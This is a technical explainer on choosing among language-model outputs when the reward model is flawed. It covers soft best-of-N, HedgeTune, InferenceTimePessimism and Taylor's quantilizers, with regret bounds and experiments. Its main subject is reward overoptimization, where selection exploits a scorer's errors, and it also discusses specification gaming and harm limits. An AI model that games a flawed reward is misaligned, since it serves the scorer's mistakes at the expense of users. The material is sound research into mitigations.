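A candidate's weight is at most e^(R_max/β), and the other N − 1 candidates each have a weight of at least 1, which limits how much more likely any answer can become than it was under the reference model. As β approaches zero, the bound approaches log N, which is looser than the known bound for best-of-N. With β fixed, it never exceeds R_max/β, however large N is, whereas the bound for best-of-N grows without limit.

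Their bound on regret has three terms:

√ε_β · (√C_proxy + √C_true) + 2R_max · √(½ log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/N)) + β log C_true

C_true is one divided by the probability that the reference model gives an answer with the highest true reward, and C_proxy is the same for the highest proxy reward. Both measure coverage, and larger values mean the best answers are rarer. ε_β measures the scorer's error as an average of the squared errors that gives extra weight to large ones. It approaches the ordinary mean squared error when β is large and the largest squared error on any answer when β approaches zero.

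The second term shrinks as N grows. A larger β makes the first term less sensitive to the scorer's worst mistakes but increases the third, which is a penalty for selecting too weakly. With a perfect scorer, the first term vanishes and best-of-N has the smaller bound. Soft best-of-N may have the smaller bound when the scorer is imperfect and its worst errors are much larger than its typical ones.

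These comparisons are between upper bounds, which need not be close to the actual regrets. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best answers by either measure have a probability of one in 1,000. At N = 64 and β = 0.2, the second term is 2.4 and the third is 1.4, although regret can't exceed 1. The bound shows which quantities matter, but an operator can't use it to choose β.

Aminian and colleagues also tested softening with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A language-model judge supplied the true reward. With a weak 7-billion-parameter scorer, quality declined at large N and softening reduced the decline, while there was less to gain from softening with a stronger 8-billion-parameter scorer. The experiment supports the direction of the theory's predictions, but it covers only one small model and two scorers.

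### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for choosing strictness, uses measured true rewards instead of bounds. These can come from people, an answer key, a language-model judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. The operator collects them once, as a calibration set, and does not need the reference model's probabilities.

The algorithm first converts the proxy scores to quantiles. The labelled answers then show how true reward varies with the quantile u, a relationship written r_t(u). The average true reward of best-of-N is the integral of r_t(u) · N·u^(N−1), and at its peak the derivative with respect to N is zero:

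∫₀¹ r_t(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

HedgeTune solves this numerically and rounds N to a whole number. In the earlier example, where the scorer is wrong about the top 2% of answers, the solution is N = 6.55, which rounds to the correct optimum of 7.

For soft best-of-N, the equation is easier to interpret. Within each batch, the algorithm calculates the covariance between true reward and score quantile, weighted by the selection probabilities, then averages it over many batches. While this average is positive, better answers among those likely to be selected still tend to have higher scores, so stricter selection helps. The average is zero at the best strictness. Best-of-Poisson has a similar equation for μ.

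The derivative can also be zero at the worst strictness, as under reward grokking, so an operator should compare the solution with nearby values. Soft best-of-N is harder to solve. Khalaf and colleagues say that their theorem about a single turning point doesn't cover it and that simple estimates of its density were numerically unstable. The labels must also cover the highest-scoring answers. At N = 64, about 63% of selected answers come from the top 1/64 of the distribution, but a random sample of 100 labelled answers would include only one or two from that range.

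In a toy problem with a known true reward, HedgeTune found the exact peak for best-of-N and best-of-Poisson. In the controlled test described earlier, a Pythia model of about a billion parameters summarized one Reddit post. The measure of success was the probability that the selected summary's true reward was at least 10% above that of a random one. Soft best-of-N's 10% advantage refers to this probability.

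Khalaf and colleagues tested trained proxy scorers on answers written by a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, using AlpacaRM for the true rewards. They repeated each scorer's training four times. Where overoptimization occurred, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen β reached the peak true reward and avoided the later decline. Tuning N or μ also reached a peak. The main benefit therefore came from choosing the strictness well, which ordinary best-of-N also allows. They add that an operator who has only preference data can still find a good setting by trial and comparison.

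### When the scorer is wrong where the weight goes

The distribution π*, which Faria and Smith call the "optimal aligned distribution", is optimal for the proxy reward. They argue that QAlign does not degrade with more computation because it converges to π*, but if the scorer overrates the answers that receive most of the weight, a more accurate sampler reproduces that error more closely. Khalaf and colleagues show this in their toy problem, where the true reward rises and then collapses even when they reweight the reference distribution exactly.

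The table illustrates this numerically for the scorer that is wrong about the top 2%. It assumes exact rejection sampling, with the score quantile as the proxy reward.

| β | Average draws | Average score quantile | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.13 |

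True reward peaks at about 0.73, near β = 0.13, and then falls. Best-of-N peaks at 0.74 with the same scorer, so exact sampling has no advantage over a well-chosen N.

A finite β limits the damage from a flawed scorer. At β = 0.2, true reward stays at 0.71 however much computation the operator adds, because extra draws only improve the approximation to a fixed target. Best-of-N has no fixed target, so increasing N makes the selection stricter whether or not the operator intends it. Faria and Smith derive an approximate equivalence for normally distributed scores, under which best-of-16 behaves like a β of about 0.62 standard deviations of the score and best-of-1,000 like a β of about 0.32. A finite β also limits the gains from a good scorer. With a perfect scorer, β = 0.2 keeps the average quantile at 0.81, while best-of-64 reaches 0.985.

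The protection from β depends on its size relative to the range of scores. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and the scorer gives harmful answers a score of 1 and all others a score of 0. Harmful answers then make up 0.3% of the output at β = 1, 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1. If raw scores are unbounded, the limit can disappear. With the earlier scorer that adds at least 100 points to one answer in 1,000, exact sampling at β = 1 returns an inflated answer almost every time, while best-of-16 returns one only 1.6% of the time. Soft best-of-N gives the same protection as best-of-N here, because neither can make an answer more than N times as likely. Converting scores to quantiles also removes this danger, because no error can then exceed 1.

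Faria and Smith chose β so that the chain accepted about half of its proposals on 128 training problems from GSM8K. That keeps the chain moving, but it doesn't measure whether the scorer is reliable enough for the weight β gives it. Their mathematics scorer was less reliable on GSM-Symbolic, which alters the numbers and wording of GSM8K problems. QAlign did better there than best-of-N because a finite β limited the effect of the scorer's errors. With enough computation, though, it only matched a majority vote that used no scorer, so the scores added nothing.

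The choice of penalty matters as well as its strength. KL uses only the logarithm of each density ratio, so it adds little penalty when a few rare answers become far more likely. Huang and colleagues therefore use a chi-squared penalty instead.

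## Rejection sampling that allows for scorer error

Huang and colleagues (ICML 2025) arrived at the chi-squared penalty by asking how much true reward any selection rule must lose when its scorer has a given average error. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, is a form of rejection sampling whose worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. Best-of-N does not achieve this in general. The word "pessimism" comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a system learning from a fixed dataset deliberately uses low reward estimates wherever the data leave it uncertain.

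### Error, coverage and regret

The analysis takes one prompt at a time and assumes that proxy and true rewards both lie between 0 and R_max. A selection method can draw N answers from the reference model and use each answer's proxy reward and probability, but it has no other access to the model or the scorer. N measures how much computation the method uses.

The scorer's error, ε, is the root of the average squared difference between the two rewards, taken over the reference model's answers:

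ε² = average of (proxy reward − true reward)²

In the example with answers A to D, the differences are −0.1, −0.1, −0.2 and 0.5, so ε² = 0.0775 and ε is about 0.28.

Regret is the average true reward of a better policy minus that of the selected answers. A policy here is any distribution over answers, such as one that always returns the best answer. The better policy's coverage is its average density ratio relative to the reference model:

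cov(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) · π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

The reference model has a value of 1. A policy that always returns an answer to which the reference model gives a probability of one in 1,000 has a value of 1,000. If a fifth of the reference model's draws are correct, a policy that picks evenly among the correct answers has a value of 5. A high value means the reference model covers the better policy poorly.

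Coverage matters because it limits how far the scorer's average error on a policy's answers can exceed ε. An answer with a probability of one in 1,000 contributes only a thousandth of its squared error to ε², so a scorer with ε = 0.01 can be wrong about that answer by as much as 0.32. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality extends this to any distribution π:

average error on answers from π ≤ √cov(π) · ε

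### A limit for every method

Suppose a scorer gives every answer 0.5. Two rare answers, each with a probability of 1%, have true rewards of 0.57 and 0.43, and every other answer is worth exactly 0.5. The scorer's error is only 0.01, but the scores don't show which rare answer is better. Always returning the better one would earn 0.57. If the two are equally likely to be the better one, every selection rule earns 0.50 on average, a regret of 0.07 that drawing more answers doesn't reduce.

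Huang and colleagues prove a general version. For every selection method and any coverage of at least 16 that the reference model allows, there is a case in which the regret is at least:

¼ · √(coverage × ε²)

In the example, the coverage is 100 and the formula gives 0.025. The proof also uses a scorer that gives every answer the same score, and true rewards that are higher for the answers the method returns too rarely.

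### The best-of-N bound

For best-of-N, the regret is at most a constant times:

R_max · coverage · log(R_max/ε) / N + √N · ε

This holds once N exceeds a multiple of coverage × log(R_max/ε). The part that shrinks with N is the loss from having too few candidates, since a small batch may contain none of the answers the better policy would give. To bound this loss, the proof compares best-of-N with a second rule that uses rejection sampling on the same batch to imitate the better policy. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer in the batch, so its proxy reward is at least as high as the second rule's.

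The part that grows with N is the loss from scorer error. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely, so its own coverage value is at most N, and the scorer's average error on selected answers is at most √N · ε. (For continuous scores the exact value is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, which lowers this limit by about 30%.)

The table shows both losses for ε = 0.01, with R_max and coverage set to 1 and with constants and logarithms ignored.

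| N | Loss from too few candidates | Loss from scorer error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.020 | 0.270 |
| 22 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.316 | 0.317 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The losses balance near N = ε^(−2/3), where each is about ε^(2/3), or 0.046. The limit for all methods is proportional to ε, which is 0.01 here. The relative gap widens as scorers improve, because a tenfold cut in ε lowers the limit tenfold but the best-of-N guarantee only 4.6-fold. The gap arises because N controls both computation and caution, so drawing more candidates to find better answers also gives the scorer's mistakes more influence.

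A better proof could not remove the gap, because for each N, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which best-of-N has a regret of about √N · ε. For N = 100 and ε = 0.01, half of the answers are good, with a true reward of 1 and a score of 0.99. One answer in 200 is flawed, with a true reward of 0.9 and a score of 1, and the rest have a reward and score of 0. A flawed answer appears in 39% of batches, and best-of-N selects it whenever it appears, which gives a regret of 0.04. For N = 10,000, only one answer in 20,000 is flawed, but its true reward is 0. Flawed answers still appear in 39% of batches, so the regret rises to 0.39.

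Proving that best-of-N can do no better than ε^(2/3) takes a more elaborate construction, with infinitely many answers. Each answer is a quarter as likely as the one before under the reference model and half as likely under the better policy, so the density ratio doubles with each answer. If the ratio stops growing after about ten answers, the coverage is 4.3 but the largest density ratio is 1,024. Best-of-N has trouble with such policies because it needs a large N to find their rarest answers.

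When the largest density ratio is small, best-of-N does much better. The loss from too few candidates shrinks exponentially, as e^(−N / largest ratio). Choosing N close to the largest ratio times log(R_max/ε) gives a regret of about √(largest ratio) · ε, up to a logarithmic factor. If answers are either right or wrong and the better policy picks evenly among the correct ones, every correct answer has the same ratio. The largest ratio then equals the coverage, and well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal.

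### How InferenceTimePessimism works

InferenceTimePessimism has a separate setting, β, for caution, which leaves N to control only computation. It works as follows:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (r − λ)/β) over these answers is 1, where r is an answer's score.
3. Draw answers again. Reject any that score below λ, and accept each of the others with probability (r − λ)/(R_max − λ).
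4. Return the first accepted answer. If N draws produce none, return one more draw from the reference model.

To find λ, the algorithm first assumes that every answer scores above the cutoff, in which case λ is the average score minus β. If the lowest score turns out to be below λ, it drops that answer and solves again. Take the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 with β = 0.2. The first attempt gives 0.525 − 0.2 = 0.325, which is above A's score, so A drops out. The other three answers must then satisfy:

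(0.4 + 0.6 + 0.9 − 3λ) / (4 × 0.2) = 1

The solution is λ ≈ 0.367. It lies below B's score, so the search ends. With R_max = 1, the rule gives:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Density ratio | 0 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 2.67 |
| Probability of acceptance | 0 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Share of returned answers | 0% | 4% | 29% | 67% |

The method needs 3.2 draws on average and gets a true reward of 0.52, compared with 0.50 without selection. A larger β lowers the cutoff and brings the output closer to the reference model's. The true reward peaks at 0.54 when β = 0.325. When β is 0.075 or below, the rule can accept only D, and the true reward falls to 0.40, the same as always returning the highest-scoring answer.

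The method tolerates a poor guess at R_max much better than exact sampling from the KL-regularized target does. Setting R_max to 2 instead of 1 raises the average number of draws from 3.2 to 8.2. For the KL target at the same β, it would raise the number from 4.9 to more than 700.

### Why the penalty limits the effect of scorer error

The acceptance rule follows from maximizing the average proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence, which is (cov(π) − 1)/2. Slightly raising the density ratio w of one answer increases the average proxy reward by r and the penalty by β · w per unit of probability moved. At the best distribution, r − β · w must therefore be the same for every answer with nonzero probability. Calling this value λ gives w = (r − λ)/β. Answers that score below λ would need a negative ratio, so they get zero probability.

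This penalty matches the worst that the scorer's errors can do. The average true reward of π is at least its proxy reward minus √cov(π) · ε. For any positive β, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives:

√cov(π) · ε ≤ β · cov(π)/2 + ε²/(2β)

The average true reward is therefore at least:

average proxy reward − β · cov(π)/2 − ε²/(2β)

Apart from a constant, this is the quantity that the method maximizes. It picks the distribution with the highest guaranteed true reward, however the scorer's errors are arranged. A better policy cannot have a higher guarantee, and comparing the two gives:

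regret ≤ √coverage · ε + β · coverage/2 + ε²/(2β)

Too large a β makes the method select too weakly, which increases the middle term, while too small a β increases ε²/(2β). The total is smallest at β = ε/√coverage, where it equals 2√coverage · ε, eight times the limit that applies to all methods. Huang and colleagues' theorem has the same three terms, but its constants differ because the algorithm must estimate λ from a finite number of draws.

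A KL penalty doesn't work this way. If a policy always returns an answer that the base model gives with probability one in 1,000, its KL is only 6.9 but its coverage is 1,000. Huang and colleagues cite a proof, from an earlier paper that several of them wrote, that sampling from the KL-regularized target can miss the √coverage · ε rate at every β.

The theorem requires about R_max/β draws, times a logarithm. With ε = 0.01 and coverage near 1, about 100 draws give a regret of about 0.01, while best-of-N has a regret of 0.046 with 22 draws. The paper also proves that with N below about 1/ε, the worst-case regret is at least about 1/N, so no method can reach 0.01 with many fewer draws. At N = 22 this limit is 0.045. Best-of-N is therefore close to optimal for small budgets, and pessimism is useful to an operator who can make more draws.

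### What "scaling-monotonic" means

As with the KL target, fixing β fixes the method's target distribution. Here no answer can become more than about R_max/β times as likely, whatever N is. More draws only improve the estimate of λ and make it less likely that the method accepts nothing.

Huang and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonic. Formally, for any fixed β, the regret bound holds at every sufficiently large N. According to a footnote in the paper, performance may still decay as N grows if the method starts out doing better than the bound requires, but it cannot fall below the level the bound guarantees.

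The table shows how large such a decline can be, using unlimited draws and the scorer that is wrong about the top 2% of answers.

| β | Average draws | Average score quantile | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 0.06 | 5.8 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 0.001 | 45 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 0.0002 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The peak of 0.77 is slightly higher than the 0.74 from best-of-N and the 0.73 from exact sampling from the KL target. With β = 0.001 and only eight draws, the cutoff usually lies just below the highest score in the batch. If the system reuses these draws and falls back on best-of-N when it accepts none, it almost always returns the top-scoring answer and earns about 0.74. As N grows, its true reward falls to 0.30. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the scorer's error ε is 0.14, which makes ε²/(2β) equal to 9.8, and with rewards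 between 0 and 1 the guaranteed level is below zero.

### Experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the method on the GSM8K test set, about 100 college mathematics and 100 college chemistry questions from MMLU, and 512 problems from MATH, a harder mathematics collection. The reference models were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters), Phi-3-Small (7 billion), Mistral-7B, Llama-3-3B and Gemma-2-2B. The scorers were the reward models OASST (1.4 billion parameters), Gemma-RM (2 billion), Llama-RM (3 billion) and ArmoRM (8 billion). The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

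The team generated about 20,000 answers per prompt and ran each method on 50 random subsets of those answers. It estimated λ from the same draws it accepted or rejected, and used best-of-N when no answer passed.

The table compares pessimism at the best β tried with best-of-N at N = 8,192. Each cell gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unselected answers, first for pessimism and then for best-of-N. A change of 100% means accuracy doubled.

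| Model and task | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |
| Phi-3-Small, GSM8K | 0.3 / −3.1 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 5.4 / 5.7 | 4.8 / 5.9 |
| Phi-3-Small, MMLU | −2.2 / −3.7 | 7.6 / 5.7 | 14.5 / 14.1 | 6.7 / 8.3 |
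| Phi-3-Small, MATH | −1.9 / −4.9 | 9.9 / 5.3 | 20.2 / 20.0 | 12.7 / 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 4.2 / −12.1 | 25.4 / 22.5 | 57.3 / 58.3 | 53.2 / 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 1.3 / −1.7 | 14.6 / 12.7 | 35.0 / 37.4 | 24.6 / 22.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 10.3 / −20.1 | 46.2 / 47.5 | 129.6 / 133.1 | 91.4 / 102.1 |
| Llama-3-3B, GSM8K | 5.2 / −4.4 | 14.4 / 11.5 | 27.5 / 27.4 | 29.7 / 30.5 |
| Llama-3-3B, MMLU | 16.8 / 16.8 | 21.8 / 20.5 | 46.6 / 44.1 | 46.9 / 52.9 |

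Pessimism scores higher in 28 of the 44 comparisons, best-of-N scores higher in 15, and one is a tie. The result depends strongly on the scorer. Pessimism leads in 20 of 22 comparisons with the two smallest scorers, but best-of-N leads in 14 of 22 with the two largest. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, which is about 1 to 2 points on GSM8K but 5 to 10 on MMLU. Pessimism helps most clearly with OASST, where heavy selection made Mistral-7B's answers to GSM8K and MATH worse than unselected ones and pessimism made them better.

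The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but fixed N at a value where best-of-N often overoptimizes. They say that best-of-N performs about as well when N is properly tuned, though they don't report the number of cases. They attribute this to the right-or-wrong rewards in all these tasks, for which their theory predicts that tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal. They expect a larger difference with finer measures, such as whether a whole proof is correct, and leave that test to future work.

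Best-of-N's clearest lead, 63.7 to 53.2 for Mistral-7B on GSM8K with ArmoRM, is well outside the margin of error. The method turns into best-of-N as β approaches zero, so a lead this large suggests that Huang and colleagues did not try small enough values of β. They also found that, among Gemma-2-2B's answers to one GSM8K problem, ArmoRM's highest score for an incorrect answer was below its highest score for a correct one, so best-of-N could only improve with a larger N. They acknowledge that pessimism can be too conservative with a scorer like this.

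As N increased, the accuracy of pessimism with a tuned β rose almost steadily. Across a range of other β values for Mistral-7B, accuracy still declined less than with best-of-N, but avoiding any decline usually required tuning β. Accuracy dipped slightly when β and N were both small, which the paper attributes to the fallback on best-of-N.

They also ran a smaller test on 128 prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended requests, with Gemma-2-2B as the reference model and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With only five subsets per prompt, the results were too noisy to distinguish the methods. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about dialogue or writing, where pessimism could in theory have a larger advantage.

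### Worst cases and the choice of β

One objection to the theory is that its lower bounds rest on invented cases, a different one for each N, in which a flawed answer is just common enough to appear in a batch of that size. In the case built for N = 100, regret never exceeds 0.1, however many answers the system draws. The √N growth therefore describes the worst case at each N and does not predict regret on any particular prompt.

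Huang and colleagues accept that average squared error may not be the tightest measure of a scorer's quality and that their bounds may therefore be conservative. They defend squared error as the most common measure and a starting point for others. They also argue that the infinite construction resembles language modelling, because its better policy exponentially reweights the reference model over a very large set of answers. That is a fair point about the distributions, but the construction also reverses the scorer's ranking by design, and real scorers need not fail in that way.

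The squared error can also overstate how much scorer error affects the selection. Adding 1 to every score and to R_max raises the squared error but doesn't change the selection, because λ also rises by 1. An operator could therefore subtract the average error before applying the bound.

The best β depends on coverage and ε, which the operator doesn't know in practice. Huang and colleagues reply that best-of-N cannot reach the optimal rate even when both quantities are known. They add that β is easier to tune than N, because a good β remains safe as the computing budget grows. They suggest tuning only β and making N as large as the budget allows.

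The formula for β can be useful even when the guarantee is weak. For the scorer that is wrong about the top 2%, suppose the better policy chooses uniformly among answers between the 78th and 98th percentiles, which earns 0.88 and has a coverage of 5. The formula then gives β = 0.063, which yields a true reward of 0.77, almost exactly the peak, although the bound guarantees only 0.25. However, estimating ε requires answers with known true rewards, and an operator who has those could also use them to tune N. The theory also sets a different β for each prompt, while in practice an operator would probably have to use one value for many prompts.

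### Later work on pessimism

*Best-of-Majority* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to tasks where a system may submit several answers and succeeds if any is correct. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) keeps the same definition of regret and seeks a balance between optimistic and pessimistic selection.

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) considers a reward that the system must learn from examples. A pessimistic system gives each answer the lowest reward that any remaining candidate reward function assigns to it. In one of the paper's examples, this leaves only an answer that is guaranteed to be good. In another, both available answers receive a reward of zero, so the system cannot return a good one.

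The optimality of InferenceTimePessimism also applies only to average true reward. Sriraman and Block observe that it can be suboptimal when the goal is a high win rate.

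## Choosing at random from a top fraction

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule than pessimism for operators who care about win rate. It ranks the reference model's answers by proxy reward and returns one at random from the top 1/M. A larger M makes the rule stricter, from no selection at M = 1 to a random pick from the top 1% at M = 100. Jessica Taylor proposed the same kind of selection ten years earlier, to limit the harm an AI system can do when its goal leaves out something important.

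### Taylor's quantilizer

Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described her method in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share q. For language models, the base distribution is the reference model, the utility is the proxy reward, and q is 1/M. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model is a natural way to build a quantilizer.

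The rule gives every answer in the top 1/M a density ratio of M and every other answer a ratio of 0. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. Since w(y) ≤ M:

average cost after selection = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · w(y) · c(y)

≤ M · Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · c(y) = M × average cost before selection

The operator doesn't need to know what the harm is or which answers cause it. If the reference model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 draws, choosing at random from the top 1% gives a harmful answer at most 10% of the time. It reaches that limit when every harmful answer ranks in the top 1%, which is a concern if the scorer tends to overrate them. To keep the rate at or below 1%, the operator would have to choose from the top 1/M with M ≤ 10. At M = 1,000, the limit is 100%, so it gives no protection.

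No rule with this guarantee can achieve a higher average proxy reward. If a rule made some answer more than M times as likely, and only that answer had a cost, the average cost would rise more than M-fold. A rule that meets the guarantee for every possible cost must therefore keep all density ratios at or below M. Under that cap, the average proxy reward is highest when the best answers get a ratio of M until their probabilities sum to 1, which is the top-fraction rule. Best-of-10 also keeps every ratio at or below 10, but its mean quantile is 0.909, compared with 0.95 for the top tenth.

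### Where the guarantee is weak

The guarantee is relative to the reference model. If 5% of that model's answers are harmful, then with M = 20 the upper limit on the chance of a harmful answer is 100%. MIRI notes that quantilization depends strongly on the choice of base distribution and behaves poorly in two other situations.

The limit multiplies with repeated use. If an agent makes ten selections in a row with M = 8, a particular sequence of choices can become 8¹⁰ (about a billion) times more likely. If each choice does its own separate harm, the total harm still rises at most 8-fold. The larger increase matters when the harm comes from a combination of choices, such as ten pieces of code that are safe individually but dangerous together. An operator could restore the limit of 8 by applying the rule to whole sequences, but would then have to score complete sequences.

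Choosing at random from a top fraction can also fail when the base distribution's ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Their average may look acceptable because large benefits offset large harms, but selection can multiply the harms without preserving the benefits.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes this condition precise. Write the true reward as the proxy reward plus a correction. Suppose that the correction averages at least −k over the reference model's answers, and that it never exceeds c, so the scorer underrates no answer by more than c. The average true reward under the top-fraction rule is then at least:

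average proxy reward − M · k − (M − 1) · c

Taylor proved the case c = 0, where the scorer may overrate answers but never underrates them. With k = 0.01 and M = 10, the rule loses at most 0.1. If the scorer can also underrate answers by up to 0.05, the maximum loss rises by 0.45, because underrated answers can offset overrated ones in the average. Carey shows that when the correction has a lower limit but no upper one, either always choosing the highest score or not selecting at all gives the best guarantee. When it has neither limit, only not selecting gives any guarantee. A learned reward model makes errors in both directions, so Taylor's guarantee applies to it most naturally as a limit on harm.

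Carey also tested quantilizers on three control tasks, each with a proxy that differed from the true goal:

- In Mountain Car, where a car must get out of a valley, the proxy was how far right the car was.
- In Hopper, where a one-legged robot must move forward, it was how far the robot leaned forward.
- In Video Pinball, it was the game score, while the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

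Carey ranked human demonstrations by proxy reward and trained each quantilizer to imitate the top fraction, rather than having it choose among finished outputs. Carey compared the quantilizers with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations and one trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the proxy.

In all three tasks, the agent that maximized the proxy got a high proxy reward and a low true one, and the quantilizers did better. The results against plain imitation were mixed. In Hopper, imitating the top 1% was substantially better than imitating everything, but larger fractions brought little improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because the correction there was never positive. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks"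 is too strong given these results. Carey mentions one possible reason for the gap: a trained quantilizer only approximates the distribution that the theorem describes.

### The same rule from a different premise

Sriraman and Block, whose paper appeared at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), start from a penalty on large density ratios. Their penalty is the E_M-divergence, which counts only the part of each ratio above M:

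E_M(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · max(0, w(y) − M)

At M = 100, a policy that always returns an answer with a probability of one in 1,000 has an E_M-divergence of 0.9, which means that 90% of its probability lies above the cap. Sriraman and Block look for the policy that maximizes:

average proxy reward − R_max · E_M(π ‖ π_ref)

Suppose a policy gives some answer a density ratio above M. Moving the excess probability to answers below the cap lowers the average score by at most R_max per unit, because scores lie between 0 and R_max. It also lowers the penalty by R_max per unit, so the policy never gets worse. An optimal policy can therefore keep every ratio at or below M, and should give the highest-scoring answers a ratio of M. The solution is the reference model's distribution restricted to answers that score above the top-1/M quantile.

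This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Sriraman and Block's preprint does not cite Taylor's paper, so the match is inferred from comparing the two definitions. If they arrived at it independently, they were not the first to do so. Carey reports that Mishra and colleagues also arrived at quantilization independently in 2017, in work on planning.

An operator who knows the cutoff score can apply it as a threshold. Sriraman and Block instead draw a fixed batch of N answers, rank them, breaking ties at random, and return one chosen at random from the best ⌈N/M⌉ (N/M rounded up). When N is at most M, this is ordinary best-of-N. The density ratio never exceeds N/⌈N/M⌉, which is at most M, so Taylor's limit on harm holds exactly even for small batches.

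The mean quantile of the returned answer is 1 − (k + 1)/(2(N + 1)), where k = ⌈N/M⌉. With M = 8, this is 0.889 at N = 8, 0.912 at N = 16 and 0.931 at N = 64, and it approaches 0.9375 as N grows. At N = 9 it falls to 0.850, because k rounds up to 2 and the answer comes from the best two of nine. Making N a multiple of M avoids this rounding loss.

### Guarantees for win rate

Sriraman and Block measure the scorer's error by pairwise disagreement. They draw two answers from the reference model and compare them by proxy reward and by true reward. The disagreement is 1 if the two rewards pick opposite winners, ½ if only one of them produces a tie, and 0 otherwise. The pairwise error ε_pw is the average disagreement. For the scorer that is wrong about the top 2% of answers, ε_pw is 0.039, and almost all of it comes from pairs that contain one misjudged answer.

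The two-line proof of Taylor's guarantee also works here. Take the cost of an answer to be its average disagreement when paired with a random answer from the reference model. This cost averages ε_pw before selection and at most M · ε_pw after it. The top-fraction rule's win rate by proxy score is 1 − 1/(2M), so its true win rate against the reference model is at least:

1 − 1/(2M) − M · ε_pw

The guaranteed win rate is highest at M = 1/√(2ε_pw), where it equals 1 − √(2ε_pw). A pairwise error of 0.02 gives M = 5 and a guaranteed win rate of 0.80. With an error of 0.125 or more, no choice of M guarantees a win rate above 0.50, the win rate of an unselected answer. The bound is therefore useful only if the scorer orders more than seven pairs in eight correctly, although the rule may work well with a weaker scorer.

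The measure also penalizes scorers heavily on tasks with right-or-wrong answers. On these tasks, at least half of all pairs are tied in true reward, because both answers are correct or both are wrong. A scorer that never gives two answers the same score disagrees with the true reward by ½ on each tied pair, so its pairwise error is at least 0.25 even if it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

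Sriraman and Block's main theorems compare each rule with a better policy π*. Regret here is the shortfall in win rate, and the bounds omit constant factors:

| | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N, for any M | (M + N) · ε_pw + E_M(π* ‖ π_ref) + e^(−N/M) |
| Top-fraction rule | M · ε_pw + E_M(π* ‖ π_ref) + 1/N |
| Limit for every method | smallest value of M · ε_pw + E_M(π* ‖ π_ref) over all M |

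The E_M term is the loss from rare answers that π* favors and a capped rule cannot return often enough. The last row means that for any selection method, there is a scorer, a true reward and a better policy for which the regret is at least that large. (The theorem assumes that no single answer has a noticeable probability.)

For best-of-N to come close to this limit, N must exceed M by a factor of about log(1/ε_pw), so that the batch is very likely to contain an answer that π* would give. The extra draws increase the influence of scorer error by the same factor. For example, if ε_pw is 0.01 and π* raises no answer's probability more than fivefold, the limit is 0.05. The bound is 0.06 for choosing from the top fifth of 100 draws and 0.29 for best-of-23. Best-of-N is thus optimal up to a logarithmic factor, provided the operator tunes N. Sriraman and Block also prove that the number of draws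 cannot be much smaller than M, because even with a perfect scorer, a method can return an answer from the top 1/M only if the batch contains one.

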